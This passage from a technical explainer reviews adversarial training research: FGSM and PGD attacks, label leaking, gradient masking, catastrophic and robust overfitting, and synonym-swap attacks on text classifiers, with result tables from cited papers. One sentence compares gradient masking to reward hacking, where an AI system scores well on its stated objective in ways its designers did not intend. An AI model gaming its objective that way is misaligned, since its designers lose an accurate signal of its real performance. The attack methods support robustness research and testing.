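| the adversarially trained model | 40.9% | 17.9% |

For the trained model, the fixed-set error of 19.6% and the fresh-attack error of 17.9% nearly agree. Training directly targeted error on fresh attacks and did not use the original model's stored examples, though the trained model had presumably met similar ones in the early steps, when it still resembled an ordinary network. The left-hand column shows the effect of selection, since examples built against the trained model fooled the original less than half as often as examples built against the original itself. But 40.9% is still a high error rate on transferred examples for a network that gets about 1% of clean digits wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this transfer to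 different models learning similar weights. A change can cause errors in a model if it is large enough and points roughly in the direction of that model's gradient.

The model was also more accurate under the fresh attack (82.1%) than on the fixed set (80.4%), which couldn't happen if the fresh attack were thorough. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so for at least 170 of them the old example fooled the trained model while the new FGSM example did not. Worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 80.4%, and it may be much lower.

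FGSM missed these errors because it tries only one altered version of each image. This is enough for a linear model, since the gradient has the same signs everywhere and one step finds the worst change exactly. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran it on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, the error rate went from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, a single step may miss the worst point. Training on FGSM makes this more of a concern, because the model needs to be right only at the point where the step lands. It can do this by becoming robust or by gradient masking, and we can't tell which from an FGSM test. So the close agreement in the table is good evidence that the model did more than learn a stored set, but weak evidence that it is robust to a stronger attack.

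### New inputs as well as new attacks

Robustness can also fail to carry over from the training inputs to new ones, even when the attack generates new examples for both. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with new PGD examples at every step. Under attack, it classified nearly all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images, the best published result at the time. Without an attack, it classified 87% of the test images correctly. On MNIST, the same kind of training gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images.

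Schmidt and colleagues proposed that robust learning simply needs more examples, and they proved it for a simple kind of data. There are two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. A typical coordinate of $\theta$ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. A single training example is then enough for 99% accuracy on clean data. If the attacker may change every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, the number of examples needed grows roughly as

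$$n \sim \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

and with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, no algorithm does much better than guessing. With a hundred times as many features, robust learning takes roughly ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still takes one.

The proof works because a few examples give the learner little information about $\theta$. After $n$ examples, with $n$ much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the learner's best estimate of each coordinate is only about $\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ in size. Across thousands of coordinates, these small estimates add up to a reliable guess on clean data. But if all of them are smaller than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, and the learner can then no longer tell the two classes apart.

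This attack depends on the training data, not on the model trained on them. One change per class works against every learning algorithm, so a stored change would work as well as a fresh one. The theorem explains why accuracy under attack drops on new inputs, but not why stored adversarial examples are easier than fresh ones. The two gaps are easy to confuse because both show up as a disappointing test score.

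The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the clouds overlap and that the learner knows nothing about $\theta$ beforehand. Schmidt and colleagues show that the kind of data matters too. When every feature is either +1 or −1, as MNIST's pixels nearly are, rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. Adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the data it needed on MNIST but made no real difference on CIFAR-10. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows another exception, in which the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow with the number of features if a linear boundary can separate the classes and still leave a margin beyond the attacker's reach.

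Two recent proofs are compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result, although they may appear to contradict it. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently showed that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. Their guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of data, and under that requirement linear classifiers need a number of examples proportional to $d$, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian clouds are an unusually easy case for ordinary learning, which needs only one example there. Robust learning needs about $\sqrt{d}$, which is still within the general guarantee of about $d$.

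The new guarantees apply to a majority vote of many models, not to a single adversarially trained model. Both methods train each model to be robust on its own random part of the data. Montasser's reason for voting is close to a mathematical statement of the gap between fixed and fresh attacks. If someone picks an altered version of a new input before a model is trained on a random sample, then for almost every input the model will rarely be wrong on that version, whichever version it is. If the attacker picks after training, the error rate can stay high however much data the model had. To fool a vote, the attacker needs one altered input that fools half the models at once.

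The number of models needed can be enormous in the worst case, and the proofs assume that each model resists every allowed change to its training inputs, which no practical attack can ensure. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting would improve adversarial training in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve MNIST networks with almost no benefit, but none of the networks had been adversarially trained.

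## Why can training on one-step attacks end in near-zero accuracy?

Accuracy under a stronger attack can fall to zero even when training generates new adversarial examples at every step instead of reusing a fixed set. This is a particular danger with one-step attacks such as FGSM. Training can reshape the network so that the attack's single gradient leads to inputs the network already classifies correctly, which makes the new examples weak.

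### Two ways to lower the loss

Training on FGSM replaces the inner maximum of the min-max problem with the one altered input that FGSM produces:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

The weights $\theta$ appear twice here. They determine how the network classifies the altered input, and also which altered input the attack produces. The loss can therefore fall through real robustness or through gradient masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call the second outcome a degenerate minimum:

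$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},\, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The loss on the FGSM example is close to zero whether or not the network is robust, so the objective doesn't favour the robust network. Tramèr and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, where an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers didn't intend. Offline training can't fail this way because its examples are fixed.

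FGSM can miss an error that lies partway along its step. Suppose the cap is 8 brightness levels and the loss along FGSM's direction is 0.1 at the start, 1.0 after 2 levels, 2.5 after 4, 1.0 after 6 and 0.1 after 8. FGSM jumps to 8 levels and returns an input with a loss of 0.1, so the network seems to withstand the attack. PGD with a step size of 2 levels reaches the error at 4 levels. FGSM can also move in the wrong direction if the loss curves so sharply next to the original input that the slope there is a poor guide to the loss in the rest of the allowed set.

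### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the image classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with FGSM versions made against the current network. The finished network classified 76.6% of unaltered test images correctly but, oddly, got up to 88.7% right after FGSM had altered them.

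A working attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Here, the model misclassified at least 12% of the test images in their original form but classified them correctly after the FGSM attack.

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the change FGSM makes to an image reveals the correct label, an effect they named label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the change, and the change is simple enough for a network to recognise. A linear classifier with two classes shows how this could work. If its weights are $w$, FGSM adds $-\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ to every image of one class and $+\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ to every image of the other. A more complex network that detects these faint patterns can identify the class without using the original image. In a deep network the changes differ from image to image, but they may still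 be predictable enough to exploit. The effect vanished with multi-step attacks, whose changes are presumably more varied.

Their remedy was an attack that doesn't use the right label. It moves the image towards $y_{LL}$, the class that the network considers least likely:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

The table gives accuracy when the same attack serves for both training and testing, with caps in brightness levels out of 255.

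| Attack | Clean images | Cap of 2 | Cap of 4 | Cap of 8 | Cap of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

A step towards a random class worked about equally well. Kurakin and colleagues also suggest running FGSM with the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, but training this way barely helped in their comparison. The resulting network got 40.0% of FGSM images right at a cap of 16, compared with 36.7% for a network without adversarial training.

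They also re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM. At a cap of 0.3, it leaked the label on only 79 of 10,000 test images, and the attack caused far more errors than that, which may be why nobody had noticed the effect before.

Stopping the leak didn't make the ImageNet network robust. At a cap of 16, adversarial training raised accuracy under the least-likely-class attack from 29.5% to 73.9%. When the attack took 20 small steps instead of one large one, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step examples rarely transfer between networks, and reasoned that this gave indirect protection against an attacker who couldn't see the weights.

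### Gradients that mislead the attack

Tramèr and colleagues examined the same network and found that it was easier to attack than this suggested. They first checked how well the one-step attack approximates the worst case. On an ordinary Inception v3, it produced on average 19% of the loss from a multi-step attack, compared with only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, also fell from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one.

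The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient hadn't vanished. The loss was steeper near the image than before, but its slope was a poor predictor of where the loss would be high. Plots of the loss around individual images showed sharp curvature very close to the original.

If the trouble lies close to the original image, an attacker can step away from it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues did this with a small random step:

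$$x' = x + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Here $z$ is random noise, and they set $\alpha$ to half of $\varepsilon$. For ImageNet, they used the least-likely-class version of the second step. The attack still needs only one gradient, and the random first step, which doesn't depend on the network, uses half of the allowed perturbation. The table below gives error rates at a cap of 16 levels. For the last column, they generated one-step examples against each of four other networks and reported the highest resulting error.

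| Network and training | Clean images | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps | One step, from another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% | 31.0% |

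Taking a random step before the gradient step raised the trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Making the first step a gradient step instead gave 58.3%, so for this network the gradient at the original image was a worse first direction than a random one. The other networks in the table, including the trained Inception ResNet v2, were more vulnerable to two gradient steps than to a random step followed by a gradient step, so masking was probably milder in that network.

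The last column suggests that the adversarially trained networks were vulnerable even to attackers who couldn't see their weights. Examples generated against another network fooled each of them more often than examples generated against the network itself, while the opposite was true for the ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues responded by generating some of the training examples against other networks, whose gradients the network in training can't distort.

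### FGSM training on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues found an even larger gap on CIFAR-10. They trained a residual network, and a version with layers ten times as wide, on FGSM examples that changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

| Training and network | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard width | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, ten times as wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
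| FGSM, standard width | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, ten times as wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |

FGSM training lowered accuracy on clean images by about five percentage points and left both networks with no measurable robustness to PGD. Both networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which Mądry and colleagues attribute to label leaking. They argue that FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that the network can overfit to them.

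The failure was not visible in the training loss. The wide network's average loss on its FGSM training examples was 0.0056, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 99.4% for the right label. Using a wider network didn't help, because it just fitted the weak examples more closely.

The size of the cap seems to matter a good deal. Mądry and colleagues note that with a small cap, the loss is often nearly linear across the allowed set. FGSM then finds examples close to those PGD finds, so it is a reasonable attack to train on.

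### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on FGSM examples may be robust to PGD for many epochs and then suddenly lose that robustness. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting. In its experiments, a reasonably robust network dropped to 0% accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs, while its error on FGSM examples kept falling. Accuracy under PGD drops on the training images too, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data.

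Wong and colleagues showed that FGSM training, which earlier researchers had mostly dismissed, could work if each attack began at a random point in the allowed set. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8 levels and tested it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Where the training attack starts | Step size | Clean images | PGD |
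|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The original image, training stopped early | 8 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| The change left over from the previous batch | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| A random point | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| A random point | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| A random point | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| A random point, training stopped early | 16 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

The two networks that collapsed have about the same clean accuracy as the robust ones, so measuring clean accuracy would not reveal the failure, but a short PGD check does. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy had suddenly dropped. Stopping early preserved about 40% accuracy under PGD, but the network had not yet learned to classify clean images well.

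"Fast is better than free" describes randomly started FGSM as just as effective as PGD training. Its own results are a little less favourable to FGSM, since PGD training with the same speed-ups reached a higher robust accuracy of 50.69%. PGD training took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM.

Wong and colleagues checked the robustness of small MNIST networks without relying on an attack. They used mixed-integer programming, which can prove that no allowed change to an image flips its label. With changes capped at 0.1, it certified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Larger networks and caps required too much computation to verify, so the CIFAR-10 figures still depend on how thorough PGD is. But the MNIST result shows that FGSM training doesn't always end in gradient masking.

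### Starting points and step sizes

Wong and colleagues think that FGSM training fails when the examples cover too little of the allowed set. Starting from the original image, FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly 8 levels, the maximum allowed, so training never includes smaller changes. With a random start and a step of 16 levels, every change reaches or passes the limit, and projection sets it to exactly 8. With a step of 10, about five eighths of the changes end at 8 and the rest fall between 2 and 8. As Wong and colleagues raised the step size, robustness improved up to 10 levels and collapsed above 11.

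The changes that PGD found are also consistent with this explanation. Against a robust network, most of them were near the cap, but against a collapsed network, more of them were at intermediate sizes, where FGSM had never produced examples.

The random step that Tramèr and colleagues used has the same limitation. It moves each value up or down by half the cap, and the gradient step then moves it by half the cap again, so the value ends at the full cap or back where it began. They trained an MNIST network on this attack, and its accuracy was over 90% against the same attack but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds and got an average of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Starting anywhere in the allowed set raised the average to 72.9%. Using a full-sized gradient step as well raised it to 86.2%, and the results varied by less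 than a point.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, dispute how much the random start achieves, reporting that it does not prevent catastrophic overfitting and that randomness is not important in itself. The collapse at a step size of 16 already shows that a random start does not always prevent it. With a step size of 8, a random start also reduces the average change from 8 levels to 6, which may be why it helps on CIFAR-10.

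But smaller changes can't be the whole explanation. On MNIST, the half-and-half attack makes smaller changes on average than the version that worked, yet training on it failed for many seeds. Coverage and the size of the changes probably both matter, but neither explanation predicts exactly when a given network will collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the same collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, which are small pattern detectors applied across an image. The collapse therefore doesn't seem to depend on depth or a huge number of weights. In an extreme case, one filter was enough to make the network highly non-linear around its inputs. They regard this local non-linearity as the main reason FGSM training fails.

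### Keeping the gradients aligned

If FGSM fails because the gradient changes too much within the allowed set, the trainer can penalise that directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a penalty with the name GradAlign:

$$\Omega(x,y,\theta) = 1 - \cos\!\Big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a random change within the cap. The cosine compares the gradient at the original image with the gradient at a random point nearby, so $\Omega$ is 0 if the two have the same direction, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. Training then minimises

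$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},\, y) + \lambda\,\Omega(x,y,\theta)$$

For a two-pixel image, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96, which gives a penalty of 0.04 before multiplying by $\lambda$. Gradients of (3, 4) and (4, −3) are perpendicular and give a penalty of 1. The penalty doesn't depend on the gradients' lengths, so making the loss flatter reduces it only if the gradients' directions also become more consistent.

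*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers) without early stopping. This let FGSM training work at larger caps and narrowed the gap to training on ten-step PGD. But GradAlign slows training, because the trainer has to differentiate through the gradients themselves to reduce the penalty.

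*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) questions whether gradient alignment is necessary. It first replaces GradAlign with a simpler penalty, which compares the network's outputs on two adversarial examples, one built from a clean image and the other from a noisy copy. It then drops the penalty and trains on both examples with the correct label. This also prevented catastrophic overfitting, which suggests that a trainer can keep the gradients reliable without measuring them. The result makes noise look more useful than Andriushchenko and Flammarion had suggested, though noise that changes the training images may act differently from noise that only moves the attack's starting point.

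An earlier MNIST experiment by Tramèr and colleagues also suggests that varied inputs help. They trained the same architecture on FGSM with and without input dropout, which blanks out a random share of the pixels during training. Without dropout, the network's error was 4.3% under FGSM but 40.6% when the attack began with a random step. With dropout, the errors were 11.6% and 11.1%, so the network did worse under FGSM but much better under the stronger attack. Dropout did little for their other three architectures, however, and they left it out on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it hurt accuracy there.

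Researchers are still working on adversarial training that needs little compute. *SORA* (2026) proposes second-order attacks, which use both the gradient and how it changes, and presents them as requiring no extra compute. GradAlign is still a point of reference in this work. *SORA* gives it a fixed weight of $\lambda=0.2$ for every architecture and dataset, and combines it with randomly started FGSM at a step size of 1.25 times the cap.

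### Signs of gradient masking

Some results are impossible under a thorough attack, so a tester who sees one knows the attack is missing errors. Other results only suggest that it is.

- **Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images.** The attacker could have left the images alone, so the attack is helping the model.
- **Accuracy rises when the cap rises.** A larger cap still allows every smaller change. This shows that an attack is weak but not that training made it weak, because the same thing can happen with an undefended network. The ordinary Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues tested went from 27.2% at a cap of 8 to 29.5% at 16.
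- **Accuracy is high under one step and near zero under many.** The one-step score then says nothing about robustness.
- **A random first step makes the attack much stronger.** This points to misleading gradients close to the original input.
- **Examples from another model do more damage than a white-box attack.** For one FGSM-trained MNIST network, Tramèr and colleagues measured an error of 3.7% under its own FGSM attack and 29.3% on examples from a different architecture.
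- **Examples built against the model rarely fool other models.** On an ordinary Inception v4, one-step examples from the ordinary Inception v3 caused an error of 39.2%, and those from the adversarially trained one 31.1%. Robust training can also reduce transfer, so this sign is weaker than the others.
- **An attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does.** This can expose masking even when PGD finds nothing.

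The last check matters because PGD can also overestimate robustness. In a later version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues report that one of their PGD-trained MNIST networks seemed to withstand very large changes when they limited the image's total distance from the original instead of the change to each pixel. The network proved much weaker against an attack that used only its decisions. They suspect that it had learned to threshold its inputs, which would hide the gradient. Passing every check therefore doesn't prove robustness, and a tester also needs attacks designed for the particular defence.

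*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) applies checks of this kind to ATDA, a published defence. ATDA trains on FGSM examples and adds loss terms that pull the network's outputs on clean and attacked images together. Its designers had reported that it withstood multi-step attacks, but in the retest on MNIST its accuracy fell from 96.37% under FGSM to 73.97% under a 30-step attack, and to 54.75% when that attack began at a random point.

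They then lowered the learning rate, which should let training find a solution at least as good on the training objective. Accuracy under FGSM rose to 98.03%, but accuracy under the 30-step attack fell to 19.91%, and to 1.23% with a random start. The original network had apparently kept some robustness only because it hadn't been trained far enough to lose it.

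## Does generating new examples at every training step close the gap?

Generating new examples at every training step narrows the gap a great deal but doesn't close it. It works only if the training attack is strong enough, and training with one-step attacks can fail completely. A network trained on new PGD examples classifies far more images correctly under a fresh attack than an ordinary network does. It still does much worse under that attack than on clean images or stored adversarial examples. The training is also slow, so researchers have looked hard for faster versions.

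### PGD training and its cost

PGD training is online training with PGD as the attack. For each batch, the trainer shifts every image by a random amount within the cap, runs PGD from there with the weights fixed, and then updates the weights on the altered images. In that update, the trainer treats the altered images as ordinary data and ignores the fact that different weights would have led the attack to different images. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. If the loss is smooth and has a single worst allowed change $\delta^*$, then

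$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

so an update that treats $\delta^*$ as fixed also lowers the worst-case loss. These conditions don't hold exactly for neural networks, whose loss has kinks, and PGD only approximates $\delta^*$. In practice, the loss under attack fell steadily during training anyway. The equation also explains why a weak attack is risky, since the update may do nothing for the worst case if the attack stops far from $\delta^*$.

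The attack takes up most of the training time, because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the computation for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. The ratio for the whole training run can be even higher, because adversarial training may also need more epochs. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network took 55 minutes, while training one adversarially took 2,027 minutes, or nearly 34 hours. The attack took 1,813 of those minutes, and the remaining 214 were still about four times the length of the ordinary run.

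A shorter attack saves time but gives up robustness, as their comparison shows.

| PGD steps during training | Clean images | 20-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.18% | 22.30% | 435 minutes |
| 3 | 89.95% | 41.38% | 785 minutes |
| 5 | 85.24% | 43.55% | 1,140 minutes |
| 10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 minutes |

Going from one step to three nearly doubled accuracy under attack, but increasing from five to ten added only 3.5 points and took almost 15 hours longer.

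### The first PGD-trained networks

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples generated with seven PGD steps. Each step changed a pixel by up to 2 brightness levels, and the total change per pixel was capped at 8. They then tested the network on fresh attacks and on examples generated using two other copies of the network.

| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
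| Clean | 87.3% |
| PGD examples built against an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD examples built against a second PGD-trained copy | 64.2% |
| Fresh PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Fresh PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The same architecture with ordinary training got only 3.5% of images right under PGD, so 45.8% was a large improvement. But the network's accuracy on examples built against the ordinary copy was 40 points higher than under the strongest fresh attack, so testing only on those examples would have made the attack look almost harmless. Examples from the second PGD-trained copy lowered accuracy much more, but it was still 14 points higher than under a fresh attack of the same length. Online training therefore doesn't remove the advantage an attacker gets from searching for the errors of one particular network.

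Results were much better on MNIST, with pixel changes capped at 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The PGD-trained network got 98.8% of clean digits right and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. When the attack took 100 steps and tried 20 random starting points for each digit, accuracy dropped to 89.3%. An ordinary network got only 6.4% right under FGSM.

### Offline and online training on text

In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) directly compared offline and online training on text, using SST-2, IMDB and BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs). The attacker could replace up to 10% of the words with synonyms, and filters rejected swaps that changed a word's part of speech, altered the meaning too much or made the text much less natural. Graduate students labelled attacked IMDB reviews almost as accurately as the originals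 (96% against 98%), but the difference was larger on BoolQ (83.5% against 89%).

They counted a text as robust only if TextFooler and their own attack, BFF, both failed on it with 2,000 queries each. Unlike TextFooler, which searches greedily, BFF keeps a queue of partly altered texts and can go back to an earlier one when the current one stops looking promising.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
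|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | ×1 |
| Offline, 1 random variant per text | 83.5% | 50.3% | 52.2% | ×1.5 |
| Offline, 12 random variants per text | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | ×11.5 |
| Offline, TextFooler | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | ×56.1 |
| Offline, BFF | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | ×60.0 |
| Online, best of 1,000 random variants | 84.9% | 68.5% | 66.0% | ×249.3 |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | ×58.0 |
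| Online, BFF | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | ×270.7 |

On IMDB, switching from offline to online training raised robustness by 18 points with TextFooler and 25 with BFF. The switch added almost no training time with TextFooler but made training with BFF more than four times slower. Online training did little harm to clean accuracy, which with BFF was 91.7% on SST-2, 94.2% on IMDB and 86.5% on BoolQ, compared with 91.9%, 93.4% and 84.5% after ordinary training.

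These figures look far better than the near-zero accuracies Si and colleagues measured, mostly because the attacks here follow stricter rules. When Ivgi and Berant ran the two attacks under TextFooler's original, looser rules, both succeeded close to 100% of the time.

Creating new text examples at every step is awkward because the attack often relies on other neural networks, which take up memory the model needs. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) generate the examples before each epoch instead. They first train for one epoch on clean text, which avoids building examples against an untrained model. Si and colleagues suspected that such examples are too easy. Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T, uses the gradient to find important words instead of deleting each word in turn, and it uses a smaller model to check that a swap preserves the meaning. These two changes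 make it nearly three times as fast as TextFooler.

On IMDB, this training cut A2T's success rate against BERT from 42.9% to 12.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49%. The results were much weaker against TextFooler, which the model had not trained on.

| Dataset | Accuracy on stored TextFooler examples | Fresh TextFooler's success, ordinary BERT | Fresh TextFooler's success, A2T-trained BERT |
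|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.96% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| MR | 57.56% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp | 87.17% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| SNLI | 41.99% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

The stored examples had all fooled the ordinary BERT. On Yelp, a set of customer reviews, the A2T-trained model classified 87% of them correctly, but a fresh attack fooled it slightly more often than before. A2T and TextFooler use the same kind of synonyms, but A2T has stricter rules for accepting swaps, so TextFooler can produce texts that the training never covered.

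### When random changes work as well as a search

In Ivgi and Berant's comparison, training on twelve random variants per text beat both kinds of offline adversarial training on IMDB and BoolQ, and took about a fifth as long as offline BFF. This is partly because offline training added only one adversarial example per text. Training on one random variant per text did about as well as training on TextFooler's examples on IMDB, but on BoolQ it added only 2 points, compared with 11.5 for TextFooler's examples.

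The number of possible variants also matters. An SST-2 sentence had about 28 on average under these rules, so a dozen random ones cover a good part of what the attacker can do. All the methods that used a dozen variants or a search finished within two points of one another. An IMDB review had about $10^{64}$ variants, and online training with BFF finished 19 points ahead of training on twelve random ones.

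Random changes to text help even though random noise did almost nothing for Goodfellow and colleagues' image classifier. This is because a single synonym can shift a sentence's score noticeably, whereas thousands of tiny random changes to pixels mostly cancel out. Trying 2,000 random variants of each review lowered the ordinary IMDB model's accuracy from about 93% to 73%.

Hauser and colleagues ran a similar comparison on AG News and short Yelp reviews. For the offline version, they ran TextFooler on each full training set and stored 103,026 examples for AG News and 179,335 for Yelp. Their low-compute alternative to offline and online training uses the current model's gradient to find the 40% of words that matter most in each text, then replaces each one with a random near-synonym.

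| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler's success | Training time | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, ordinary | 94.57% | 84.99% | 19 minutes | 2 |
| AG News, stored examples | 94.26% | 56.20% | 45 hours | 2 |
| AG News, random synonyms | 94.82% | 52.37% | 5.5 hours | 12 |
| AG News, online | 92.83% | 34.54% | 160 hours | 12 |
| Yelp, ordinary | 97.31% | 90.47% | 32 minutes | 2 |
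| Yelp, stored examples | 96.65% | 95.12% | 57 hours | 2 |
| Yelp, random synonyms | 97.10% | 29.79% | 9 hours | 12 |
| Yelp, online | 95.94% | 59.52% | 108 hours | 5 |

On Yelp, 57 hours of offline training left the model slightly easier to fool. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the stored examples were too weak. Yelp reviews are easier to attack, and TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, so 26% of its Yelp examples differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. Random replacement always changes 40% of the words, no matter how fragile the model is, and creates a new variant of each text in every epoch.

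The Yelp results don't show that random synonyms work better than online training, because the online run needed too much computing time and was stopped after five epochs, before it had converged. On AG News, where both ran for twelve epochs, online training was better by 18 points. Offline training, which uses stored examples, ran for only two epochs, and this may explain some of its poor results. Still, there seems to be little reason to use it here, since random synonyms did better on both datasets in less than a fifth of the time.

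### Reusing examples from one epoch to the next

Stored examples become less effective because the weights change after the attack. If the weights change only a little, the examples should stay useful, and Zheng and colleagues found this to be the case. They saved a copy of a network after each of several successive epochs of adversarial training, then measured how well examples built against the three preceding copies worked on the next one. Transfer was above 0.93 on both an error-based and a loss-based measure, where 1 means the examples kept their full strength. Examples from networks trained with other random seeds transferred less well.

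Their method, ATTA, therefore keeps the altered version of each image and uses it as the starting point for the attack in the next epoch. The total change from the original image is still capped. The attack takes only one gradient step per epoch, but it gets stronger as training goes on. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, it reached the same loss as a new 12-step attack. On MNIST, 40 epochs of single steps matched a new 35-step attack.

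This works only with two adjustments. Training usually crops and flips the images at random, so a change saved in one epoch wouldn't line up with the image in the next. ATTA undoes the crop or flip before it saves the change. The weights also shift a lot in the early epochs, which makes the first saved changes useless later, so ATTA periodically discards all saved changes and starts again from the original images.

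Zheng and colleagues report that ATTA reached robustness comparable to standard PGD training on CIFAR-10 in about 2 hours instead of 33. On MNIST, it took 5 minutes instead of 65 and reached 96.31% accuracy under attack. ATTA updates each example against the current network in every epoch instead of making a new one from scratch.

### Robust overfitting

Longer training on newly generated examples can reduce robustness to fresh attacks. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues and measured robustness throughout training. After 100 epochs, the schedule cuts the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Accuracy on test images under a fresh PGD attack then jumped to 56.8%, but soon began falling and ended at 48.6%. Accuracy on training images under attack kept rising. Rice and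 colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting. It differs from the catastrophic overfitting of FGSM training, in which robustness to PGD collapses on the training images too.

They found the same pattern on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset and cap | Best accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under PGD at the end |
|---|---|---|
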